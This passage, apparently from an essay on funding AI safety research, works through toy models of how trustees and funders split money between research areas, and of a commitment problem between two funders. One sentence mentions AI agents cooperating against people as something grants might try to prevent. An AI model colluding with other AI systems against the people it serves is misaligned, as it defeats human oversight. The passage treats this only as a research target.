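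Suppose a fund has $10 million to divide between two areas, and the benefit in each grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good. A trustee who thinks the first area matters three times as much as the second should give it $9 million, while a trustee with the opposite opinion should give it $1 million. Both would fund a portfolio, but they disagree about where $8 million should go. If extra money lost its value faster, so that each doubling of spending added the same benefit, they would give the first area $7.5 million and $2.5 million respectively, reducing the disagreement to $5 million. How much a portfolio narrows the disagreement therefore depends on how quickly each area runs out of good projects, and the agendas contain no estimate of this.

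MxS's *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025) asked 48 experts which measures they would choose if money and talent were unlimited. This is a good way to collect ideas, but it removes the need to set priorities among them.

Grants in a portfolio can also partly cancel each other out, as may happen when one makes AI agents better at cooperating and another tries to stop them from cooperating against people. Two funders could do better by discussing their plans and choosing projects they both value.

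Suppose two funders have $5 million each. Each cares only about her own favourite project and a shared one, and thinks a dollar does 80% as much good in the shared project as in her favourite. If both fund their favourites, each gets $5 million worth of good by her own standards, whereas if both fund the shared project, each gets 80% of $10 million, or $8 million worth. In this simple case, the shared project is the better joint choice whenever both funders value it more than half as much as their favourites.

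However, each funder would do even better by paying for her favourite project while the other paid for the shared one. She would then get $9 million worth, and the other funder only $4 million. They face the same commitment problem as two AI agents that cannot trust each other's promises, though charities can solve it more easily by publishing their grants or paying in stages. Multi-agent evaluation and incident reporting are good candidates for such a deal. Interpretability may be a weaker one if Critch was right that companies would increasingly pay for it themselves.
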